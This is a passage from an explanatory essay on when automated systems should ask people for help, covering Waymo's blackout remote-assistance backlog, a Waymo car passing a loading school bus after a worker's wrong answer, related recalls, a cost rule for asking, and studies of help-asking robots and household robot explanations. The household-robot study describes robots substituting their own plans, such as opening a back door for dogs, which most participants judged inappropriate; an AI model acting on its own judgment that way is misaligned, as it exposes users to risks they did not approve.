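A simple example shows why the delays grew so quickly. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that 20 workers are on duty and that each can answer two questions a minute, so that together they can answer 40. On a normal evening the cars ask 30 questions a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. Then the power fails and the cars ask 50 questions a minute. The workers answer as fast as before, but every minute the backlog grows by

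50 − 40 = 10 questions.

A new question waits one minute for every 40 questions in the backlog, because the workers deal with those first.

| Minutes since the surge began | Questions waiting | Wait for a new question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1 minute 15 seconds |
| 8 | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 7 minutes 30 seconds |
| 55 | 550 | 13 minutes 45 seconds |

After eight minutes, every car that asks a new question stops for long enough that the commission counts the stop. If the surge ends after half an hour and the cars go back to asking 30 questions a minute, the workers can clear only 10 old questions a minute, so they need another half an hour to catch up.

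A real backlog would eventually stop growing, because a car that is waiting at one junction cannot drive to the next and ask again. But waiting cars create new problems for the cars behind them. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in pictures of the blackout were blocking other robotaxis. Workers may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Smith also suspects that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than a shortage of workers alone. For example, if workers answer questions strictly in the order they arrive, a car at an empty junction may get its answer before one that is blocking a fire engine.

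Waymo plans staffing from records of how many questions its cars send in each city and at each time of day. This works when the questions arise separately, such as when one car encounters cones and another encounters a parked lorry an hour later. In a blackout, hundreds of cars send the same question at once, and past averages do little to predict that surge.

### Fewer questions and an earlier warning

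Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, which lets its cars account for the dark signals and reduces the number of questions. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about signals and is revising its old confirmation rules to suit a larger fleet. At the March hearing, it described a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

In the invented example, cutting the questions from 50 a minute to 30 would prevent the backlog. An alert after five minutes would reach managers when 50 cars were waiting. On 20 December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension of rides, long enough for the invented backlog to reach 550 cars. How much the alert helps depends on how quickly managers then park cars or find more workers.

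Marking a region replaces hundreds of identical requests with a single decision. That decision is also better informed, because someone who knows about the power cut understands the situation better than a worker looking at one junction. But a mistake would affect every car in the region. If the power came back and nobody removed the mark, cars might be too ready to treat a working signal as a dark one.

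Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and, if necessary, will also limit the number of cars by taking some out of service. This reduces the number of new questions, but workers still have to answer the cars that are already waiting.

None of the remedies that Waymo listed for the commission limits how long a car waits for a reply. Aurora (2026) designed its driverless trucks to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers. A Waymo car waiting for a person's confirmation at a dark signal also had an alternative, because it could already treat the junction as a four-way stop by itself. After a minute without a reply, it could have crossed slowly in its turn or pulled over to the kerb.

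Crossing without an answer is also risky. Cars asked about only some of the dark signals, presumably the ones where they were least certain, so a car that gave up waiting would be crossing at the more difficult junctions. Pulling over is therefore the better default where there is room, except after a crash that may have left someone under the car, as in the Cruise case.

Smith argues that if a car waiting for help pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, it has not reached a minimal risk condition, and Level 3 may be a more accurate label than Level 4. He wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition, which would prevent a company from describing a car waiting in the middle of a junction as having reached safety.

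### What passengers and bystanders are told

The commission also asked whether the stopped cars had passengers. Waymo answered by describing its general procedures. If a car cannot continue, Waymo tells passengers to stay seated with their seat belts fastened, but they may leave if they think it best. They get these instructions from the app, the screen in the car, a safety video and support staff.

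When a car detects that something has interrupted its trip, support staff contact the passengers. Waymo's help pages say staff will tell them more about the problem and whether the car can continue by itself. If it cannot, staff send someone to the car and stay on the line until that person arrives. Passengers can also call for help from the screen. Waymo's passenger safety plan, in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), says staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds.

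These are notifications, but passengers still have to decide whether to stay in the car, so they need to know why it has stopped and how long it may be there. A message such as "Waiting for a person to confirm that the junction is clear" would help more than an instruction to remain seated. Waymo already has a similar accessibility setting that gives spoken information, such as why the car is yielding. It is mainly for people with impaired vision, but it could also help anyone in a car stopped at a dark junction.

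Remote staff can also play recordings to people outside through the car's external speakers, including "I can't move at the moment but help is on the way." Other drivers then know to go around the car, but an ambulance crew needs it to move. Emergency workers can speak to Waymo staff through the car or call a hotline, and the staff can then authorise the police to drive the car manually. During the blackout, the surge that delayed answers to the cars also delayed answers on the hotline.

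### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that swing out from a bus to stop traffic. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction on a road with no central divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

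NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), based partly on video, gives this sequence:

1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus. No other vehicle had done so.
2. Three vehicles travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it.
3. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time from the Waymo car's direction.
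5. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary account in March 2026. The account does not explain why the worker answered "No". The worker was in the United States, so Waymo's use of overseas staff cannot be the reason.

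The car's first response was better than those of the worker and the five human drivers who passed the bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. The car obeyed that law until a person told it, in effect, that the law did not apply.

### What "No" could have meant

The car's question combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. A worker who could not see any signals might also have answered "No", although "I can't tell" would have been more accurate. The car needed to treat a worker not being able to see the signals very differently from a worker clearly seeing that they were off.

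The question also did not mention that the car had stopped for the bus, or that it would drive past if the worker said no. A worker who thought they were helping label an object might take less care than one who knew they were letting a car drive past a group of children.

Asking only about "active signals" may be too narrow a test. In its own investigation of Waymo and school buses, NHTSA also covers cars that pass a bus while it is preparing to load passengers or finishing loading them. If the car asks just before the lights come on, a correct "No" could still be a poor reason to drive on.

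The worker could watch and rewind the car's video, so the worker probably had much of the same evidence as the car. However, the worker had to interpret the scene within seconds, while the car had been detecting the bus since before it stopped. Four vehicles had driven past the bus as though it were not loading, which may have misled the worker. The worker could also have missed the flashing lights in a quick look at the video, because they are dark for part of each cycle. The NTSB has not endorsed either of these possible explanations.

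A better request would have been "I have stopped for what looks like a school bus. Are any red lights flashing or stop arms out? If you say no, I will pass it." The worker should also be able to answer "can't tell", and the car should then stay stopped. Asking about the stop arms is important because they stay visible between flashes of the lights.

### Whether the answer should have released the car

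How much a "No" should count depends on how confident the car was beforehand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the car was 90% sure the bus was loading, and that workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If the worker says "No", the chance that the bus is loading is still

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16,

or about one in six. If the car had been only 50% sure, the same answer would have reduced the chance to 2%. An answer from a reliable person can therefore settle a real doubt, but it should not be enough to overturn a confident and cautious reading. The NTSB does not say how confident Waymo's software was.

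The calculation also assumes that the car and the worker make mistakes independently. If low sun hides the lights from the cameras, it may mislead both the car and the worker, and the worker's answer then adds less than the formula suggests.

A car that mistakenly stays behind an inactive bus delays traffic, usually for a short time, while one that mistakenly passes an active bus may hit a child. It would be reasonable to let one worker make a car more cautious immediately, but require stronger evidence before the car becomes less cautious. The car could require a second worker to agree, or check for itself that it can no longer see a stop arm.

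However, asking would be pointless if the car never accepted an answer that contradicted its own assessment. It would stay stuck behind a broken-down bus, or keep waiting for an empty bag in its lane even after a worker had identified it. People are often better than software at recognising unusual objects or understanding what someone in the road is trying to do. A school bus's signals, though, are standard equipment with a fixed legal meaning, so the software should be able to recognise them. Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice, but this one did not reject the worker's answer.

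### The earlier school bus recall

Waymo had already tried to correct its cars' behaviour around school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault in software that Waymo deployed widely from September 2025. A car would stop for a school bus, then set off again to clear the road because the software wrongly classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo had installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

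In that fault, the car overrode its own decision to stop and did not ask anyone first. In the January incident, it asked a person, and the answer led it to leave too early as well. The recall had addressed one cause of leaving too early, but it did not establish a general rule that a car stays stopped while it can see an extended stop arm.

Austin's school district has reported at least 19 incidents involving its buses and Waymo cars, some of them after the correction. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported violations happened after Waymo had installed the new software.

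### Police officers and closed lanes

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns junctions where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand, as they did in San Francisco during the blackout. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and says that each recall appears to cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

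An officer's signal to stop remains in force until the officer waves the car on, even if a bus drives between them. The car apparently needed to remember the signal after it could no longer see the officer. Factories use a manual reset for the same reason where a light curtain cannot detect someone standing beside the robot arm.

Remembering an officer's instruction doesn't fully solve the problem, because the officer may leave without releasing the car. Hogan raises other difficulties in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, such as a person who is not a police officer waving a car through a red light. These are good questions to send to remote assistance, because a worker can rewind the video to see what the officer last signalled and whether anyone has taken over. The car should stay stopped until it gets an answer, unless it is blocking an emergency vehicle.

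The other recall covers cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. Waymo recorded eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Remote assistance offers little protection against this error, because a car that does not recognise a closure is unlikely to request help. California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways across the country while it works on a remedy.

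## Robots that calculate when to ask for help

A Waymo car that asks about a dark traffic signal waits for the answer, so its designers had to decide how uncertain the car must be before it asks. Designers can set that threshold by judgement or have the robot compare the likely downsides of each response.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an early example from office software of a program that calculated when to ask. LookOut, a Microsoft program, read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, and in between it asked the user. Horvitz gave each possible outcome, such as opening the calendar for someone who didn't want it, a value between 0 and 1, and LookOut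 chose the response with the highest expected value. The thresholds therefore depended on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the probability had to be higher before LookOut acted.

LookOut also had a default for when the user didn't answer. It waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Doing nothing is a safe default for calendar software, but it isn't always safe for a robot.

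### A cost rule for notifying and asking

A robot that has met an unexpected condition can make the same kind of comparison, using the chance of harm instead of the chance that somebody wants a meeting. The rule needs six numbers:

- *p* is the chance that continuing does harm.
- *H* is the cost of that harm.
- *N* is the cost of a notice, mainly the interruption.
- *v* is the chance that a notified person intervenes in time.
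- *D* is the cost of asking and waiting.
- *e* is the chance that a person wrongly approves a harmful action.

For simplicity, we assume that refusals cause no loss and that people always approve harmless actions. The table uses invented values: *H* = 10,000, *N* = 5, *v* = 0.5, *D* = 50 and *e* = 0.1.

| Response | Expected cost | If *p* = 0.05% | If *p* = 0.5% | If *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
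| Continue silently | *pH* | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Continue and notify | *N* + (1 − *v*)*pH* | 7.50 | 30 | 255 |
| Ask and wait | *D* + *epH* | 50.50 | 55 | 100 |

Each response is the cheapest at one of these levels of risk. A notice becomes cheaper than silence when *p* is above

*N* / (*vH*) = 5 / 5,000 = 0.1%,

and asking becomes cheaper than a notice when *p* is above

(*D* − *N*) / ((1 − *v* − *e*)*H*) = 45 / 4,000 ≈ 1.1%.

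Slow answers raise the second threshold. If *D* rises to 500, as it might in a backlog like Waymo's during the San Francisco blackout, asking is worthwhile only above about 12.4%. Unreliable answers, like the one about the Austin school bus, also raise it. With *D* back at 50 and *e* at 0.4, the threshold is 4.5%.

If people approve at least half of the harmful actions (*e* ≥ 0.5), asking is never better than a notice, however likely the harm, because a notice prevents half of the harm with a tenth of the burden. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, *e* was about 0.86.

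The value of a notice depends on how much time people have to act. If harm would come too quickly for anyone to intervene, the notice is useless and *v* is zero. With the original values of *D* and *e*, asking would then be better than silence above about 0.6%, if the robot can hold still while it waits.

It is unrealistic to assume that refusing a task causes no loss, because the task stays undone. Suppose that loss is 500, whether the robot or a person stops the task. The risk above which the robot should ask changes only slightly, to about 1.2%. Above about 31%, however, the robot minimizes expected loss by staying stopped without asking anyone, because the danger of a wrong approval outweighs the chance of finishing the task. The same reasoning supports the kind of interlock that the Therac-25 lacked.

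### Where the probability comes from

*p* is usually the hardest of the six numbers to find. Many robots now use a language model to plan their actions, and a designer could have the model state its confidence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested this with software agents built on four language models, in tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task.

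Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, found a way to use a model's confidence without trusting it. Their system, KnowNo, relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to turn unreliable scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model receives a written description of the scene, the user's instruction and a few examples. It proposes four actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
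2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The system reads off the probability of each letter and uses it as a confidence score. Comparing single letters avoids a bias in comparing whole sentences, whose probability depends heavily on their length.
3. Before deployment, the designers run these steps on a set of calibration scenarios, typically 400, in which they have labelled the correct action. They use the results to set a threshold.
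4. In a new task, every option that scores at or above the threshold goes into the prediction set.
5. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from the set. If the correct action is not there, the person halts the robot.

### An example with four options

Suppose a user says "Put the bowl in the microwave" and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The designers want the prediction set to include the correct action in at least 85% of tasks.

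For each of the 400 calibration scenarios, they subtract the model's confidence in the correct action from 1. A high result means that the model gave the correct action little weight. They sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one in position

401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up to 341.

If that result is 0.78, the threshold is 1 − 0.78 = 0.22. For a target of 95%, they would take the 381st result instead. If that result is 0.90, the threshold falls to 0.10.

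| Option | Confidence | In the set at 85%? | In the set at 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.31 | Yes | Yes |
| Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.12 | No | Yes |
| Do something else | 0.09 | No | No |

At either target the robot has to ask, and at 85% it asks, "The plastic bowl or the metal one?" If the user had said "the plastic bowl", the model might have given that option 0.93, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking. Stricter targets lower the threshold, so the sets are larger and the robot asks more often.

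The 85% comes from the ranking. If the new task is of the same kind as the calibration scenarios, its result is equally likely to take any place among theirs. The correct action is in the set if that result is no higher than the 341st, and the chance of this is at least 341/401, or just over 85%.

This argument holds even if the model is poor. With a worse model, the calibration results are higher, the threshold is lower and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which tended to choose the letters D and E over A and B. KnowNo still met its 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for the Google model they mainly used.

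### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo's guarantee applies to the share of tasks that the robot completes, with help where it asks. Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly more cautiously than in the example, so that they could be 99% confident that their particular calibration set delivers the target. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- New tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, and each is independent of the others.
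- The person chooses the correct action whenever it is in the set, and halts the robot when it is not.
- The written description of the scene includes the relevant objects.
- The robot can successfully carry out whichever action it or the person chooses.

The second assumption sets *e* to zero in the cost rule. If people instead answered one question in ten wrongly, and a robot asked in 67% of tasks, wrong answers alone would cause nearly 7% of tasks to fail. A person who sees two plausible options may also pick one without noticing that the correct action is missing.

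A robot that is right 95% of the time at each of ten independent steps completes only about 60% of its tasks, so a guarantee on each step would not be enough. KnowNo instead scores each calibration task by the model's lowest confidence in a correct action at any step, which makes the guarantee apply to the whole task.

The guarantee also counts every failure equally, whether the robot puts a block on the wrong side of a bowl or starts a fire in the microwave. A designer who cares about *H* would need a stricter target for dangerous tasks, or a separate rule that keeps metal out of the microwave.

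### How often KnowNo asked

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options to the set, starting with the most likely, until their combined confidence reaches the target. This method uses the model's confidence without correcting for any inaccuracy in it.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the robot knew. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot using KnowNo succeeded in 74% of 50 trials. It asked for help on 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. The simpler method, adjusted to make equally good plans, asked on 72% of steps and in every trial. Without help, the robot succeeded in 38% of trials.

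In another experiment, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed ambiguous instructions, some of which could lead to unsafe actions. KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of tasks, above its target of 85%, but completed only 76%. In the other 11%, the plan was right but the robot failed to carry it out, for instance by dropping something. KnowNo asked for help in 67% of tasks, compared with 81% for the simpler method. Without help, the robot completed 51% of tasks.

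These help rates (the share of decisions on which a robot asks a person) are far too high for daily use. An owner who had to answer a question in two out of three tasks might prefer to do the tasks themselves. But Ren and colleagues wrote the instructions to be ambiguous, and a robot that mostly heard clear instructions would ask for help less often.

### Training a model to ask less

KnowNo calibrates a language model without retraining it. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) instead fine-tuned a small language model, training it further on examples of the task, to reduce unnecessary questions. They penalised the model whenever the correct action was in the prediction set but a wrong action had also scored above the threshold, because the robot would then have asked a question that a better model could have avoided.

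The tests used a simulated grid world where a robot picks up keys, balls and boxes. Before fine-tuning, the model was so often confident and wrong that the robot had to ask for help at every step to meet a 95% target. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the help rate to 12.7%, and adding the extra penalty cut it to 9.7%. Both fine-tuned versions produced correct plans in 98.7% of missions. The penalty also raised the share of missions that the robot planned without any help from 41.2% to 49.8%.

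Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model better at the task, and the penalty helped less as the target became stricter. With an 85% target, the penalty reduced the help rate from 3.7% to 1.0%. With a 96% target, the rate only fell from 14.4% to 13.3%, so a robot that has to be right almost always will still have to ask for help fairly often.

### Asking a question or asking for a lesson

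In the kitchen, a person's answer about which bowl to use does not help if the robot cannot grip the bowl. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, criticise KnowNo for assuming that a robot can always carry out the chosen plan. Their robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, then compares the descriptions with the instruction and can choose "none of the above".

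Conformal prediction again decides which options stay in the set, and the robot has three possible responses:

- If one movement remains, it carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks a question.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and guide the arm, and later learns from the correction.

In one test, the user told the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, the vision-language model tended to approve one of them and ignore the possibility that the user was left-handed. To address this, Yuan and colleagues had the model list what the user might mean before it judged any movement.

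Human effort was measured as the share of steps on which a person intervened. When the arm placed a cup in a bin, the share was 6% with the new method, 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot called for help because several copies of its control program disagreed. For inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. The 6% for block insertion understates the effort of the person who stepped in at will, because they also had to watch every run. But a clarifying question counted as only one step, which favours the new method if questions are disruptive.

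Clarifying questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15%, and learning from the corrections raised it by about another 15%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a few lucky runs could account for much of the difference. Distinguishing a quick question from a handover in which somebody has to steer the arm is useful for the cost rule, because *D* is much lower for the question.

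### Models that output movements directly

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into small movements of the arm and gripper instead of choosing from a list of actions. Mistakes often build up gradually, for example as the gripper drifts away from a carrot, so there may be no single moment when the robot chooses wrongly.

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small additional program that uses the model's uncertainty as it produces each movement to predict when the robot needs help. They trained one version on an expert's step-by-step labels and another only on whether each run succeeded. In familiar tasks, the first version matched the expert's labels on 89% of steps.

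A conformal threshold did much worse. It was calibrated to miss no more than 20% of the steps where the robot needed help, and it caught about 82% of them, roughly as intended. But the calibration did not limit unnecessary requests, and only about a third of the robot's requests were necessary. The threshold agreed with the expert on fewer than half of the steps.

In runs that failed, the trained version with detailed labels first asked for help after about 5.6 steps and made about seven requests per run. The other trained version first asked after 7.9 steps and made fewer than two. In successful runs, where every request was unnecessary, they averaged 0.7 and 0.1 requests, respectively. The earlier warnings are worth having if a failure could hurt someone, but probably not if the worst likely result is a dropped carrot.

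Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead set a limit on the share of tasks that fail. Their program estimates how far the robot's next movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the estimate is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, they try ten candidates on complete tasks in a simulator. They keep only those with so few failures that a true failure rate above the limit would be very unlikely, and pick the one that makes the robot ask least often.

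This test is demanding. Suppose the limit is 10% and a threshold produces no failures in 50 runs. A robot that really failed 10% of the time would manage this with a probability of

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0052.

With ten candidates and 95% confidence overall, each has to get below 0.005, so 50 perfect runs are not quite enough and 51 are.

Liu and colleagues tested three robot models on four groups of simulated tasks. They also had each robot ask for help equally often but at random moments, to check whether the timing of the requests mattered.

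| Robot model | Success without help | Success asking at random | Success asking when uncertain | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 54.9% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 60.3% | 68.6% | 33.3% |

Most of the gain came from asking at the right moments. The robots met their success targets in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task group. In the other, their success rate was 78.9%, against a target of 80%.

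However, the targets were modest, only 35% to 40% for the longest tasks, so a robot could meet its risk limit while failing most of the time. The "expert" was another trained program that answered instantly, whereas a person who had to supply half of a robot's movements would in effect be operating it by remote control.

Designers can also start from the amount of help available. *VLAConf* (2026) tests a robot that hands control to an expert program once, for a short time, in about 10%, 20% or 30% of runs. The test selects the riskiest runs using complete recordings. A working robot could not do this, because it has to decide before the run ends.

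The help rates in these studies are hard to compare because some studies count questions, others count steps under human control, and the tasks differ widely in difficulty. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, warns that such figures are very sensitive to calibration and the choice of threshold. It recommends publishing them with details of the detector and the calibration data.

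### Conditions that the calibration did not include

All of these methods learn from past tasks, but an unexpected condition may be unlike anything in those tasks. The robot with the groceries might describe the kitchen to its language model as a counter, a table and two bags, without mentioning the wet paint. The model might then give "put the bags on the counter" a confidence of 0.95. The prediction set would contain only that action, so the robot would ruin the paint without asking anyone.

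Calibrating on the right kind of tasks does not fully solve the problem, because the guarantee is an average across tasks. If something unexpected happened in no more than 15% of tasks, a robot could meet an 85% target by completing every ordinary task and failing all the unexpected ones, which are the cases where people most need it to ask for help.

The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. When Karli and colleagues moved objects around and introduced new ones, the conformal threshold produced many false alarms, and its accuracy was close to chance. It still caught most of the steps where the robot needed help. Asking too often is better than failing to ask, but constant false alarms lead to alarm fatigue.

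Other results are more encouraging. Wang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned grid-world planner on 80 missions with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, none of which had appeared in its training or calibration. It produced correct plans in 98.1% of them, with a help rate of 6%. However, the missions were of the same four types as before, such as fetching one object and putting it next to another, so the test included new objects but no new kinds of failure. Karli and colleagues' trained program also carried over fairly well from a real toy kitchen to quite different simulated tasks.

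Designers can also build in a margin for change. Robust conformal prediction enlarges the prediction sets enough to cover any shift up to a chosen size. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to planning safely in changed environments. Larger sets make the robot ask more questions, and somebody has to decide in advance how large a shift to allow for. Another option is to recalibrate, as Liu and colleagues do every time their robot adds new corrections to its memory. This helps with the next task of that kind, but not with the first.

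"None of the above" is useful when the model can detect that its other options are bad. It would not have helped with the paint, because putting the bags on the counter looked like a good option.

For these cases, a robot needs triggers that do not depend on its confidence. Designers can't list every unexpected condition, but they can list signs that the robot's model of the scene may be wrong, such as an impact, the disappearance of a person it was tracking, or a disagreement between two sensors. After any of these, the robot should treat *p* as unknown and stop or ask, even if its prediction set contains a single action. The Cruise robotaxi had the first two signs when it began to pull over.

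## What people want from household robots when a task goes wrong

A robot that calculates when to ask for help needs estimates of how much its questions bother people and how much they mind when it continues without asking and makes a mistake. Both vary by household. Researchers have mostly studied them by showing people a robot whose task goes wrong and asking what it should have done.

### Six stories about a changed plan

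The example of the robot that finds wet paint on the kitchen counter comes from one of these studies. Lee and colleagues recruited 162 people online and assigned each person one of six stories in which a robot could not do what its user had asked. Each participant saw four versions of their story in random order.

| What the robot did | Found its action appropriate | Found its explanation helpful |
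|---|---|---|
| Did nothing and explained nothing | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Changed its plan and named the type of problem | 47.5% | 58% |
| Changed its plan and gave the reason for the problem | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Changed its plan and gave reasons for both the problem and the new plan | 76.5% | 93.2% |

The robot changed its plan in each of the last three versions, so the rise from 47.5% to 76.5% came from the explanation. One participant who was told only the type of problem complained, "my request conflicted with existing rules, but what rules?" When given the full reasons, people tended to see the change as deliberate rather than as a malfunction. The differences between versions are probably larger than they would be in a real kitchen, because a vague explanation looks worse to someone who has also read a full one.

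The first version is harder to compare with the others because the robot did nothing and said nothing. No version had the robot stop and explain, or ask whether the table would do. The study therefore shows that people prefer a changed plan to silent inaction, but not whether they prefer it to being asked. Some people also seem to have answered carelessly, since 13.5% found an explanation helpful when the robot had given none.

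People's approval of the new plan depended heavily on the story. The last column gives the share who found it inappropriate, across the three versions in which the robot changed its plan.

| Request | Problem | New plan | Found it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the groceries on the counter | Someone was painting it | Put them on the table | 11% |
| Bring a drink | The user did not say which | Chose one using the user's habits and preferences | 18% |
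| Clean the kitchen table | Someone else was using it | Cleaned the counter, because the user usually did so before dinner | 37% |
| Fill the dining-room vase with flowers from the garden | The robot could not get outside | Took the flowers from the living-room vase | 51.9% |
| Walk the dogs | The robot was physically unable to | Opened the back door to let them play outside | 65% |

In the sixth story, the request broke another person's rule and was also beyond the robot's abilities, and 23.4% objected to the new plan.

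An owner who dislikes having the groceries on the table can move them in a minute. Participants worried that an open back door could let the dogs escape or a burglar get in. The problem with the flowers was not dangerous, but it left the user with an empty vase in the living room and more flowers to pick. In the kitchen table case, people were uneasy about what the robot knew, and one asked, "How did it even get to know my routine?"

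These figures all come from versions in which the robot gave some explanation. Explaining the open door evidently did not make it acceptable to most people, so an explanation helps a reasonable plan much more than a dangerous one.

### When people wanted the robot to stop

In their second study, Lee and colleagues had 24 people talk to a Temi, a wheeled robot with a screen. Each participant gave the robot a task and turned to something else. A storyboard then showed what the robot had done, and the participant asked the robot why. Eight people saw stories about safety, eight about privacy and eight about "complexity", which here means extra work or expense for the user.

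Seven of the eight people who saw the safety stories considered the risk severe. Five wanted the robot to stop without making changes of its own, tell them what was wrong and let them decide what to do next. "I just want the robot to stop before something bad happens," one said. Some also wanted fixed rules, such as going back to the previous step or contacting a responsible adult in the household.

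In the complexity stories, six of the eight participants wanted the robot to estimate the consequences first. If the consequences were minor, they wanted it to act and give a short summary, with more detail on request. People did not mind when it sorted the children's toys into the wrong places, because the room was mostly tidy. If the consequences were serious, they wanted it to stop, explain the problem and suggest alternatives. In one story, the robot tried to open a door it could not manage and spilled the groceries. Participants thought it should have stopped at the door and called for help.

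That rule works only if the robot predicts the spill, and a robot that had predicted it would presumably not have tried the door. The safety rule has the same weakness, because a robot that opens the back door for the dogs may not have recognised any danger.

People disagreed about privacy. In the stories, the robot read text messages and listened to conversations to work out what its user wanted. Four people wanted it to act by itself within limits they set beforehand, such as which rooms it may enter and what information it may use. Five wanted it to tell them when a privacy risk came up, or when they asked, and to say where its information came from. Lee and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance, but the four people who proposed this were the same four who did not consider the privacy risk severe. The other four might have wanted the robot to ask every time.

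These groups are very small. If five of eight people want a robot to halt, a 95% confidence interval for the share in the wider population runs from about 24% to 91%. The numbers also count only the people who raised a point in an interview, and people who didn't mention it did not necessarily disagree.

### Which explanations people found useful

Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, showed 372 people a video of a Baxter robot failing to hand over a cup. The viewers did not know that the cup was slightly out of reach. In the six versions of the video, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and kept reaching towards it. It also shook its head in half of the versions.

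People wanted an explanation after every version. The gestures were meant to hint at the problem, but they caused new confusion. Viewers took the headshake for disobedience and could not tell what the robot was trying to do with its arm.

When Han and Yanco asked people why they wanted an explanation, 26% said the robot had not done what they expected. Another 22% wanted to know whether it could do the task and would do it correctly. About 12% wanted to fix the robot or get somebody else to fix it, and nearly 6% wanted to correct their own actions. An explanation such as "I can't reach the cup" would help all of these people, because they would know to move the cup.

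A smaller survey suggests when a robot should offer an explanation without being asked. Wang and colleagues, who designed the robot that explains any step its user would not expect, gave 33 people from universities short stories about a robot cleaning a kitchen. In one, the user asks it to load the dirty cups into the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first and leaves the cups on the table. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30. For a surprise rating of *s*, the fitted odds are

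0.22 × 3.30ˢ.

At a surprise rating of 1 (no surprise), the odds that someone would want an explanation are 0.73, or about 42% of people. At a rating of 3, the odds are 7.9, or about 89%. The true multiplier on the odds for each one-point rise in surprise could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9 to 5.6. Even that range may be too narrow, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people, and answers from the same person tend to be alike.

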